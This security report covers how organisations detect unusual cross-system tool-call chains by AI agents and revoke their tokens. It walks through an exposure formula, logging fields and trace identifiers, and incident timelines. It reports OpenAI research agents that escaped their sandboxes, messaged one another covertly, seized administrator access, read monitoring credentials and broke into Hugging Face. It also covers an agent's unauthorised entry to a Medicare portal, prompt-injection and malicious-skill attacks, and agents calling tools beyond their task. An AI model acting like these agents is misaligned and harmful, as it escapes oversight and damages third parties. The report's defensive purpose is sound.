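# Detecting Unusual Cross-System Call Chains and Revoking AI Agent Tokens Quickly

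## What is a cross-system call chain, and why does revocation speed matter?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A customer support agent, for example, might read a ticket, look up the customer in a database and write a reply. A tool call is a request to an outside function or service, including its arguments and the response. A call chain is the ordered series of tool calls in one task, and it is cross-system when the calls reach systems that are administered separately.

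An ordinary access check tests whether a caller has permission for a single operation. A chain of calls can pass that check at every step and still email customer data to a stranger. Catching such a chain requires a detector that analyzes the sequence of calls, and stopping it requires revocation, which means withdrawing the agent's access. Both take time, and the agent keeps working until its access is withdrawn.

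### Tools, tokens and gateways

South (2025) says in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that agents differ from conventional software because the model makes decisions while it runs. The same instruction can lead to different calls on different days, so a fixed list of expected calls describes an agent less well than it describes a payroll program.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP call is a short structured message. The example in the maintainers' post on the July 2026 version names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request stands alone and an application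 that needs continuity has to pass an identifier from one call to the next.

An agent usually presents a credential to get its call accepted. The common scheme is OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the internet's main standards body, explains it with a photo-printing service. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues the printing service an access token. The printing service presents that token to the photo site, which acts as the resource server and decides whether to serve the request. The process is the same when an agent replaces the printing service, because the user has still delegated some authority to a program.

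An access token works for a limited period, called its time to live (TTL). South notes that a long task can outlast the first access token, which is one reason to also give an agent a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. An earlier IETF draft describes two kinds of token. One is only an identifier, and the resource server can ask the authorization server whether it is still valid, a step called introspection. The other contains the authorization itself in verifiable form. A resource server can check this self-contained token without contacting the authorization server, so it may keep accepting the token after someone has revoked it.

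API keys are cruder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes them as secrets that work for whoever holds them, so the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorisation optional. If an MCP server implements it over HTTP, the client must attach an access token to every request, and the server must accept only tokens issued for that server. An agent that works across four protected servers therefore carries four tokens, possibly from four authorization servers. Each MCP server may also need another credential to log in to the platform behind it, such as a customer database, and South found that this login often relies on custom code.

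Many organisations put a gateway between agents and tools to log, allow or refuse each call. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place it. A check close to the model has the most information about the task but little power to enforce anything, since calls can go around it. A check close to the data is hard to get around but often has no information except the credential.

### A support agent and its two chains

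Suppose a software company runs a support agent with access to a ticket system, a customer database, a document store and email. In its normal call chain, the agent reads a ticket, reads that customer's record and replies in the ticket. Then calls made with the agent's credentials follow a different chain. They read a ticket, export many customer records, open the document store and email an outside address.

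The company would want to stop the second chain, but its access checks would allow every call because the agent uses each of those permissions in its everyday work.

| Call in the unusual chain | Permission it needs | Everyday use of that permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Read tickets | Every task begins this way |
| Export many customer records | Read customer records | Looking up whoever wrote in |
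| Open the document store | Read documents | Finding manuals and contract terms |
| Email an outside address | Send email | Customers have outside addresses |

Narrower permissions would help a little. The company could forbid bulk exports, for instance, but the agent could still read the records one at a time. The underlying difficulty, according to Surapani and colleagues, is that an OAuth permission such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content. They also complain that a role such as "support assistant" bundles permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

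Several other works reach the same conclusion. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an agent that combines calendar, contacts and email tools to leak personal data while each operation stays within its authorised capabilities. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that per-call authorisation cannot detect this kind of attack. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes a per-call authorisation system, concedes that a series of small transfers, each within the rules, could exceed an aggregate limit. These constructed cases show that data can leak even when every call passes its check, but they don't show how often such chains occur.

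Sometimes even the tool names in a chain look harmless. *ACaM* (2026) gives an example with two tools, one that fetches news and one that synchronises a user's preferences. The news tool stores its access token in memory that both tools share. The preferences tool then sends all of that memory, including the token, to its own server. Someone reading the chain would see a news lookup followed by a settings update.

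One answer is to write rules about combinations of calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that once an agent has read confidential material, it loses the ability to send anything outside for the rest of the session. This rule would stop the support agent's second chain, but applied strictly it would also stop the first, because the agent's job is to read a customer's record and then write to that customer. This is why there is interest in detectors that compare a chain with the agent's usual behaviour.

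### What can produce an unusual chain

With a **stolen token**, someone has copied the support agent's credentials and is making the calls from elsewhere, perhaps while the agent is idle. The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) explains that in the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chat product, the attackers used tokens that already carried permission, without logging in. SC Media's *Four lessons from the Salesloft OAuth hack* stresses that such a token triggers no second-factor prompt because it authenticates as the application itself.

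**Hostile text can mislead an agent.** The ticket itself contains an instruction, disguised as a request from the audit department, to export the customer list and mail it to a given address. This is called prompt injection, and it exploits the agent's inability to reliably separate text it should read from text it should obey. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a case of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The problem is worse when the agent works across separate systems, because no single system records everything the agent does. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, sketches a hypothetical agent that uses one credential to read a planted instruction in one company's marketing software, then uses another to forward sales data from a second company's database.

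**An agent can exceed its task without an attacker's involvement.** In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would do. All seven called more than they needed, by about 0.7 calls per request on average. The wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times the minimal set.

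Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes leaving out a needed call is *r* times as bad for the agent as making a needless one. The agent then does best to call any tool whose probability of being needed exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* = 9, the threshold is one in ten, which many marginal tools exceed. They present this as an interpretation and do not claim that models compute it. Their standard for a needed call is also deliberately strict, since it counts only what the user's literal words require, and some users would welcome the extra lookup.

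Programming agents show the same tendency. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a failure of authorisation, because users seldom list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. Deleting the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it designed its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often it occurs in everyday use. An extra balance lookup is also much less serious than emailing customer records to a stranger. More serious cases do occur. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts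 more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

**A new but legitimate task** can produce the same four kinds of call in the same order. For example, a manager asks the support agent to warn every customer affected by a defect. The agent reads the ticket that reported the defect, exports the list of affected customers, fetches the approved notice from the document store and starts sending email. Agents also change over time. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any new release of its code. A description of normal behaviour from last month may therefore be out of date.

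The causes can combine. In one case, an attacker talked an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, into revealing an API key and then used the key for about three weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

The right response depends on the cause. Shutting down the support agent does not stop a thief who holds a copy of its token. Revoking the token stops a misled agent for now, but if the hostile ticket is still in the model's context, the agent may resume as soon as it gets a new token. An agent that overreaches needs tighter permissions or clearer instructions. In the case of the defect notice, revocation would only leave customers without a warning. When the alarm goes off, the log may not show which cause is at work, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

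### Counting the calls that get through

A simple formula gives the exposure, meaning the number of calls the agent (or the thief) makes before access ends:

calls made = call rate × (time to detect + time to decide + revocation delay)

The time to detect runs from the first unwanted call to the alarm. The time to decide runs from the alarm to the order to revoke. The revocation delay runs from that order until every relevant system refuses the agent's calls. This delay can continue after a system acknowledges the revocation, because some gateways may not yet be enforcing it, as Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*.

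In an illustrative example, an AI agent makes 5 calls a second at each of two organisations, and both have a detector that needs 40 seconds to raise an alarm. At the first, an analyst takes 10 minutes to review the alarm, and the token keeps working for another 15 minutes. At the second, software decides in 1 second, and every system refuses the token 3 seconds later.

| | Detect | Decide | Revocation delay | Total time | Calls made | Largest term |
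|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 40 s | 10 min | 15 min | 1,540 s | 7,700 | Revocation delay (58%) |
| Fast response | 40 s | 1 s | 3 s | 44 s | 220 | Time to detect (91%) |

In the slow organisation, a better detector helps very little. Halving the detection time prevents only 100 of the 7,700 calls. Cutting the revocation delay to 3 seconds prevents 4,485, but 3,215 still get through because the analyst takes 10 minutes to decide. Automating the decision alone leaves 4,705. The organisation has to shorten both delays, but if it automates the decision, nobody checks whether the chain was a defect notice. In the fast organisation, halving the detection time also prevents 100 calls, which is nearly half of the total, while further work on revocation could prevent at most 15.

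The faster an agent makes calls, the more get through before its token is revoked. Kolhe, who works for the identity vendor Okta, puts the pace of agents at 5,000 operations a minute, or about 83 a second. He gives no measurement to support this figure, so it is best read as a vendor's claim. At that pace, the slow response would let through about 128,000 calls and the fast one about 3,700.

The formula counts calls, which are an imperfect measure of harm. If each call returns a page of 100 customer records, 7,700 calls expose up to 770,000 records and 220 calls up to 22,000. But the support agent's unusual chain needs only four calls to do some damage, which takes less than a second at 5 calls a second. Even the fast organisation would lose whatever the first email contained. Preventing that loss requires blocking the email before it goes out, because revocation, however quick, can only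 limit how often the chain repeats and how far it spreads.

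## What do recent incidents show about detection and cut-off times?

The incidents below give rough values for the three delays in the exposure formula. In most cases with known dates, detection took far longer than revocation. In one case, the longest delay was between the alarm and the decision to act.

The table covers five incidents. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, has three rows because OpenAI cut off its agents twice and Hugging Face cut them off in between. Times are in UTC.

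| Incident | First known misuse | Detection | Cut-off | Credentials to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | 19 or 20 August, by Salesloft | 20 August | Drift's access and refresh tokens, plus any keys in the stolen data |
| OpenAI's research systems, first round | 26 May 2026 | Late May, by an internal team; 27 June and 5 July, by monitoring | 5 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July | A shared agent credential and administrator tokens |
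| Hugging Face | 10 July 2026 | Probably 13–16 July, by Hugging Face | By 16 July, hour unknown | User tokens, then cloud, database, messaging and code credentials |
| OpenAI's research systems, second round | 8 July 2026, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03, by monitoring | From 19 July, 17:37 | Administrator accounts, a signing key and cloud secrets |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Unknown | None known |
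| Exposed OAuth application secrets | Unknown | Date unknown, by Microsoft | Unknown | Application secrets and the tokens obtained with them |
| METR's API key | Unknown | Unknown | About three weeks after the first misuse | One API key |

These cases are a selected sample. Companies seldom publish an incident in which a detector raised an alarm and someone revoked the token a minute later, so the table probably makes the typical response look slower than it is. Incidents that nobody noticed are also missing, which has the opposite effect. The Medicare case would be one of them if OpenAI had not gone back through old runs. The table includes only two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, but the company has warned far more organisations than that. Many of the dates also come from companies whose own conduct is in question.

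### Thieves with working credentials

In the Drift case, the thieves held tokens that let Drift, the sales chat product, read its customers' records in Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Google dated the data theft from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August. The thieves also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

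Salesloft, the company behind Drift, announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day, although Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) says the company confirmed the issue on 19 August. According to an advisory on the website of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, all Drift tokens were revoked on 20 August. The thieves had also taken refresh tokens, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*, so revoking only the access tokens would not have been enough.

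Revocation therefore came within about a day of detection, but twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last one that Google dated. Revoking the tokens within seconds of the alarm would have prevented very little of the theft, whereas an alarm on 9 August could have prevented most of it. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* gives the number of victims in its title, while CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports "up to 700" affected Salesloft customers.

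The 20 August cut-off applied only to Drift's own tokens. The thieves were searching the stolen records for other credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud, and those kept working until each customer replaced them. Salesloft asked customers in its notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. Google warned the public on 26 August, so for six days a customer who relied on the notice had little reason to replace a cloud key that an employee had once pasted into a support case. Faster notification would have helped, since only the customers could find and replace those keys. Wiz recommended replacing the credentials of every application connected to Drift, including applications unrelated to Salesforce.

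The thieves in the Drift incident used an application's credentials, and attackers have since used AI agents to find such credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub, a code-hosting site, for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to prove its identity to the authorization server and obtain access tokens. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations.

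Revoking a token does little against someone who holds the application secret, because they can request another token. The owner has to replace the secret and revoke the tokens already issued. Microsoft's summary of the campaign gives no times, so readers can't tell from it whether detection or revocation was slower. It does say that the secrets were in code on GitHub before any agent used them, and the exposure formula leaves out that delay. An owner who finds an exposed secret during that delay can replace it before the first unwanted call.

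In about three weeks, an attacker using a stolen METR API key consumed model credits that METR valued at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update. That averages roughly $29,000 a day, or $1,200 an hour. At that rate, revoking the key in three seconds instead of three minutes would have made little difference, but noticing the misuse on the first day would have saved more than half a million dollars.

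Attackers can also finish before a daily log review would catch them. Biometric Update relays a 2026 report from Google about a suspected criminal who planned, built and ran a mass credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours, using an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud and ran the agents from there, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. The six hours cover only the attacker's work, not the time the victims took to notice or to revoke anything, which may have been much longer.

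### The first cut-off at OpenAI

The intrusion into Hugging Face began with agents misusing access that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI was running its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and the agents used a shared credential to fetch software packages from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May 2026 they began using that credential to leave messages for one another on the server. On 26 May, agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

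An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the agents continued and gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were also using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

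OpenAI took eight days to revoke anything. The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July, and an alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day. The scanning had been detected fairly quickly, perhaps because scanning is conspicuous, but the decision to let the run continue caused the long delay.

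The staff's mistake is understandable because the evaluation asked agents to attack software, so a sign of an attack could look like the test working as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. They had to decide what to do without understanding a warning sign that other employees had seen weeks earlier.

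The cut-off did not last. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came online, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the route to administrator access, but the agents it restarted on the same kind of task found another way out. Keeping the evaluations off until someone understood the agents' behaviour might have prevented this second escape, whereas faster revocation on 5 July would not have.

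### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. At 04:38 the next morning, agents obtained credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and 26 minutes later those credentials were on the agents' message board. Stopping the agent that had found them would no longer have been enough, because others could use them, so Hugging Face had to revoke the credentials.

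Hugging Face was dealing with credential theft by an unknown attacker, which was in fact a group of OpenAI's own agents that had gone beyond their task. This limited how each company could respond. Hugging Face could revoke its tokens but could not stop the agents, while OpenAI could stop the agents but did not yet know what they were doing.

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one part of Hugging Face's systems. By the early hours of 13 July they were downloading private source code. Willison (2026) drew up this chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. Schneier noted in *More on the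 OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to the evaluations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means between 13 and 16 July. The company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and correlating several of them revealed the break-in. By the time of the disclosure, it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

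Without the exact hour of detection or revocation, nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how long it took to act on the alarm. Detection took at least 43 hours, even if the alarm came at the very start of 13 July, and the agents had done much of their work by then. They had moved through the clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weak point, although the company doesn't say so explicitly.

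Earlier revocation could still have helped, but only before the break-in. The 14 user tokens were publicly exposed, and the agents shared them about 19 hours before obtaining the first production credentials. If Hugging Face had found and cancelled those tokens first, the agents would have needed another way in. They might have found one, since agents in a separate OpenAI workload had already used other exposed Hugging Face tokens in May.

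The attack was fairly slow in terms of the exposure formula. Hugging Face's log held more than 17,000 events. If they all fell between the first theft of production credentials and the end of 13 July, they averaged about four a minute, far below the pace Kolhe claims for agents. The log may have missed actions, and the average may hide bursts, but the several days of access seem to have mattered more than the number of calls per second.

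Hugging Face was also delayed in working out what the agents had done. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. An organisation that relies on a hosted model to decide which credentials to revoke could have its requests blocked in the same way during an incident.

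### The second cut-off at OpenAI

Hugging Face had contained its part of the intrusion by 16 July, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. Detection took about 98% of the time from regained access to the first stopped run, and the remaining five and a half hours look negligible by comparison.

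At 14:43 agents took credentials from a compromised machine and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying host machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs. This is the clearest case in the sample for a faster cut-off, because OpenAI would probably have prevented all of these steps if it had stopped the agents within an hour of the alert.

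On 13 July the agents had also stolen the key that the package server used to sign its tokens, and on 19 July other agents recovered it and made themselves a new administrator token. Cancelling individual tokens would have achieved little while agents could sign new ones. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They found and stopped the last version of the research model on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

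During the clean-up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which helped OpenAI recognise that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI has since set a response target for its monitoring, which uses a model to check its agents' reasoning and actions. The monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limit of about an hour in total would have stopped the agents by about 13:03 after the 19 July alert, well before the 956 secrets were read. However, that alert came from a different monitoring tool, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets the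 target. Staff could also reach the wrong conclusion within their 30 minutes, as they did on 27 June.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the company tuned its monitor during its review of the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour it had found. Recognising that behaviour afterwards is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar case. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

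The times given for 19 and 20 July come from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to cover only 7 to 13 July in their published 91-page analysis. That period excludes both the second cut-off and the decision of 27 June.

### The Medicare portal

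In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then read public and non-public files on the Medicare portal. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC).

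Faster token revocation would have made no difference, because there was no token to revoke. OpenAI told the Australian agency that its model had needed no account or password, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials. OpenAI could have ended the access by stopping the agent, or Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have ended it by fixing the flaw in its server. The dates on which either happened are unknown.

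Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, 55 days later, after retrospectively reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

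OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency, which had not known about the flaw. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They opened the email on Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the vulnerability on Monday. An alert that reached the right engineer on the night of the breach could have saved nearly three months.

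## What must be logged to follow one agent across several systems?

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held records of the same intrusion, but they took days to connect those records and managed it partly by luck. An organisation that wants to follow its agents within seconds has to put a common identifier into every system's log beforehand.

Each service logs only the requests that reach it. In the support agent's unusual chain, the customer database records an export and the email service records a message, but neither entry refers to the other. The agent's own log can be just as incomplete. When Datadog, which sells monitoring software, watched its own agents, it found that an application log could contain an agent's final call but not the prompt, document or tool result that led to it (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*).

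### The fields of a joined record

An investigator who wants to join records across systems needs eleven fields. The examples come from the support agent's export of customer records.

| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana, a support employee | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | support-agent, version 3.2 | Which program acted, and whether it had just changed |
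| Task | Answer ticket 813 | Whether the call suits the job |
| Session | The agent's run from 10:00 to 10:20 | Which calls share the same model context |
| Token identifier | Token 5521 | Which token to revoke |
| Parent call | Step 4 of the agent's run | What triggered the call |
| Tool | export_customers | Which function ran |
| Arguments | Region: all | What the agent asked for |
| Response | 4,000 records | What it received |
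| Decision | Allowed under rule 12 | Which check let the call through |
| Time | 10:00:04 | Where the call falls in the chain |

The log needs separate fields for task and session because one session may cover several tickets. If ticket 813 contains a hostile instruction, that text may still be in the model's context when the agent starts ticket 814.

The token identifier must not be the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use the token. The Drift thieves searched customer records for credentials left in them. Many self-contained tokens include a serial number in a field named `jti`. For other tokens, the logging software can store a one-way hash, a fingerprint that does not reveal the token. A responder uses the identifier to find the token to revoke, then searches the logs for the identifier again after revocation to see whether any system still accepts the token.

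The user and agent fields should come from the token as well. Every request under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes the client's name and version, but the client supplies them itself, so an impostor could copy them.

### How an identifier passes from call to call

A trace identifier is a random number that stands for one task and travels with each call. The usual format comes from W3C's *Trace Context*, a specification from the web's main standards body. It gives this example of a header named `traceparent`:

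`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The header's four parts are a version number, the trace ID, the parent ID and a set of flags, as http.dev's *Traceparent* explains. The support agent's software would create the trace ID when it starts on ticket 813. When it calls the database tool, it sends the trace ID and the ID of its current step, which becomes the parent ID. The tool records its step under that parent, replaces the parent ID in the header with its own step's ID and passes the header to the database. The trace ID stays the same throughout, and the parent IDs link each call to the one that caused it.

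Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests carry the same value in a metadata field named `_meta`. An accepted MCP proposal standardized the key's name, because a trace would break if one developer wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix. According to the maintainers' post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a trace can now start in the application that hosts the agent, continue through the MCP server to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree.

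This works only as far as each service stores the identifier and passes it on, and outside vendors may do neither. Engineers also built tracing to find slow or failing requests, and many keep only a sample to save money. If three systems each kept a random 10% of calls independently, a chain with one call in each would be recorded in full only once in 1,000 times. The flags in the header let the systems share one sampling decision, which raises the figure to 10%, but losing the other 90% of chains is still too much for a security team.

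OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in these records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and a call ID when a tool runs, and leaves out arguments and results unless the operator opts in. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's ID, its version and a conversation ID. MCP's maintainers have deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and now point developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records.

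Every OpenTelemetry trace record also holds the time and the parent call. However, the list of agent fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no entry for the task, the user who delegated it, the token, or the decision to allow or refuse the call. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which software ran, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised it. Operators can add their own fields, but two companies may choose different names for the same field. The standard names may also change. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

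### A token that names both the user and the agent

A trace ID does not prove who made a call, since any caller can send any number. The authorization server can supply better evidence by naming both parties in the token. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020 for exchanging one token for another, defines a field named `act`, short for "actor", for this purpose. The relevant part of the support agent's token would look like this:

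`{"sub": "dana", "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}`

The outer `sub` (subject) names the user whose authority the agent is using, and the `sub` inside `act` names the agent. Without the `act` field, the database would log the export under Dana's name alone. Levine and colleagues describe this problem with agents that borrow a developer's credentials. The log shows that the developer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the developer or the agent made the request.

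The field can also record a chain of delegation. If the support agent hands part of the task to a translation agent, the outermost `act` names the translation agent and a second `act` nested inside it names the support agent. Under RFC 8693, the resource server must base its access decision only on the user and the current actor, so the earlier actors are only information for the log. The authorization server signs a self-contained token, so the agent cannot alter these names. They help an investigator only if the authorization server includes them and the resource server logs them.

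### Joining three logs

Suppose the support agent is working on two tickets at once. Ticket 813 contains the hostile instruction, and ticket 814 is a customer's request for a copy of their contract. The table leaves out the document store and shortens the trace IDs. The email service's clock is six seconds behind.

| Log | Time in the log | Account | Action | Trace ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | 10:00:01 | support-agent | Read ticket 813 | 7c1 |
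| Ticket system | 10:00:02 | support-agent | Read ticket 814 | 9e4 |
| Customer database | 10:00:03 | support-agent | Read 1 record | 9e4 |
| Customer database | 10:00:04 | support-agent | Exported 4,000 records | 7c1 |
| Email service | 10:00:02 | support-agent | Sent an attachment to an outside address | 9e4 |
| Email service | 10:00:03 | support-agent | Sent an attachment to an outside address | 7c1 |

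An analyst can select the rows with one trace ID. Trace 7c1 contains a ticket, an export and an email, while trace 9e4 contains a ticket, one record and an email. Without the trace IDs, the analyst could not tell which email followed the export.

Each protected MCP server accepts only tokens issued for it, so the three rows in trace 7c1 may have three different token identifiers. The analyst looks up the identifiers in the authorization server's records and confirms that all three tokens list Dana as the user and support-agent as the actor.

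To put the calls in order, the analyst needs a log that records them all by one clock, such as the agent's own log or a gateway's. The email service's clock is six seconds behind, so sorting by the logged times would place the email at 10:00:03, a second before the export, and the chain would look harmless. Adding six seconds gives 10:00:09, five seconds after the export. The parent IDs don't settle the order if the agent's software made both calls as steps of the same run.

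The joined record shows that the agent exported 4,000 records and then sent an attachment to an outside address, but it does not show what the attachment contained. Datadog's detectors have a similar limit. One of them links a prompt that seems to ask for stolen data with sensitive tool output in the same session. Levine and colleagues treat a match as a possible leak, which responders must confirm with evidence that the data went somewhere.

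Now suppose the company's support agent and reporting agent share one account, ai-service, and neither the database nor the email service stores trace IDs. The reporting agent exports 4,000 records every morning for the finance team. The logs show that ai-service exported 4,000 records and, five seconds later, sent an attachment to an outside address. The reporting agent may have made its usual export while the support agent sent a customer a manual, or the support agent may have done both. The analyst can't tell from the logs which happened. If the company revokes the account's token to be safe, it stops both agents. With separate accounts, the analyst could have matched rows by account and time even without a trace ID, although that match is less reliable when one agent handles many tickets at once.

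### Where to record the calls

An organisation can record calls in the agent's own software, at a gateway or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent. The table compares what each can capture.

| Activity | Agent's own software | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool call | Prompt, arguments and response | Tool, arguments and decision | A connection, usually with encrypted contents |
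| Script that contacts a service directly | The command that started the script | Nothing | The program and the address it contacted |
| Connector on a vendor's servers | The request and the result, if the vendor returns them | Nothing, unless the vendor routes calls through it | Nothing |
| Delayed job on another system | The call that scheduled the job | The same call | Nothing from the job itself |
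| Stolen token used from elsewhere | Nothing | Only calls that go through it | Nothing |

Logs from the agent's software provide the most context, but they can miss what happens around the model. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack that used a malicious skill, an add-on package of instructions, for Claude Code. The skill ran a command that fetched the developer's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker while the software was still preparing the prompt. The model refused to run the skill, but only after the token had been sent. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would show only the refusal. A monitor in the operating system could have recorded the command and the outgoing connection.

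A gateway can read the method and tool name of each MCP call from its headers, and the server rejects a request whose headers and body don't match. Recording calls this way takes little processing, but the headers omit the arguments. A gateway that reads only headers would record that the support agent sent an email but not who received it, and would have trouble telling the contract from the leak. MCP also lets a server ask the user a question partway through a call, such as whether to delete three files. The client then sends the original call again with the answer attached, so a gateway that only counts requests would record two calls for one action.

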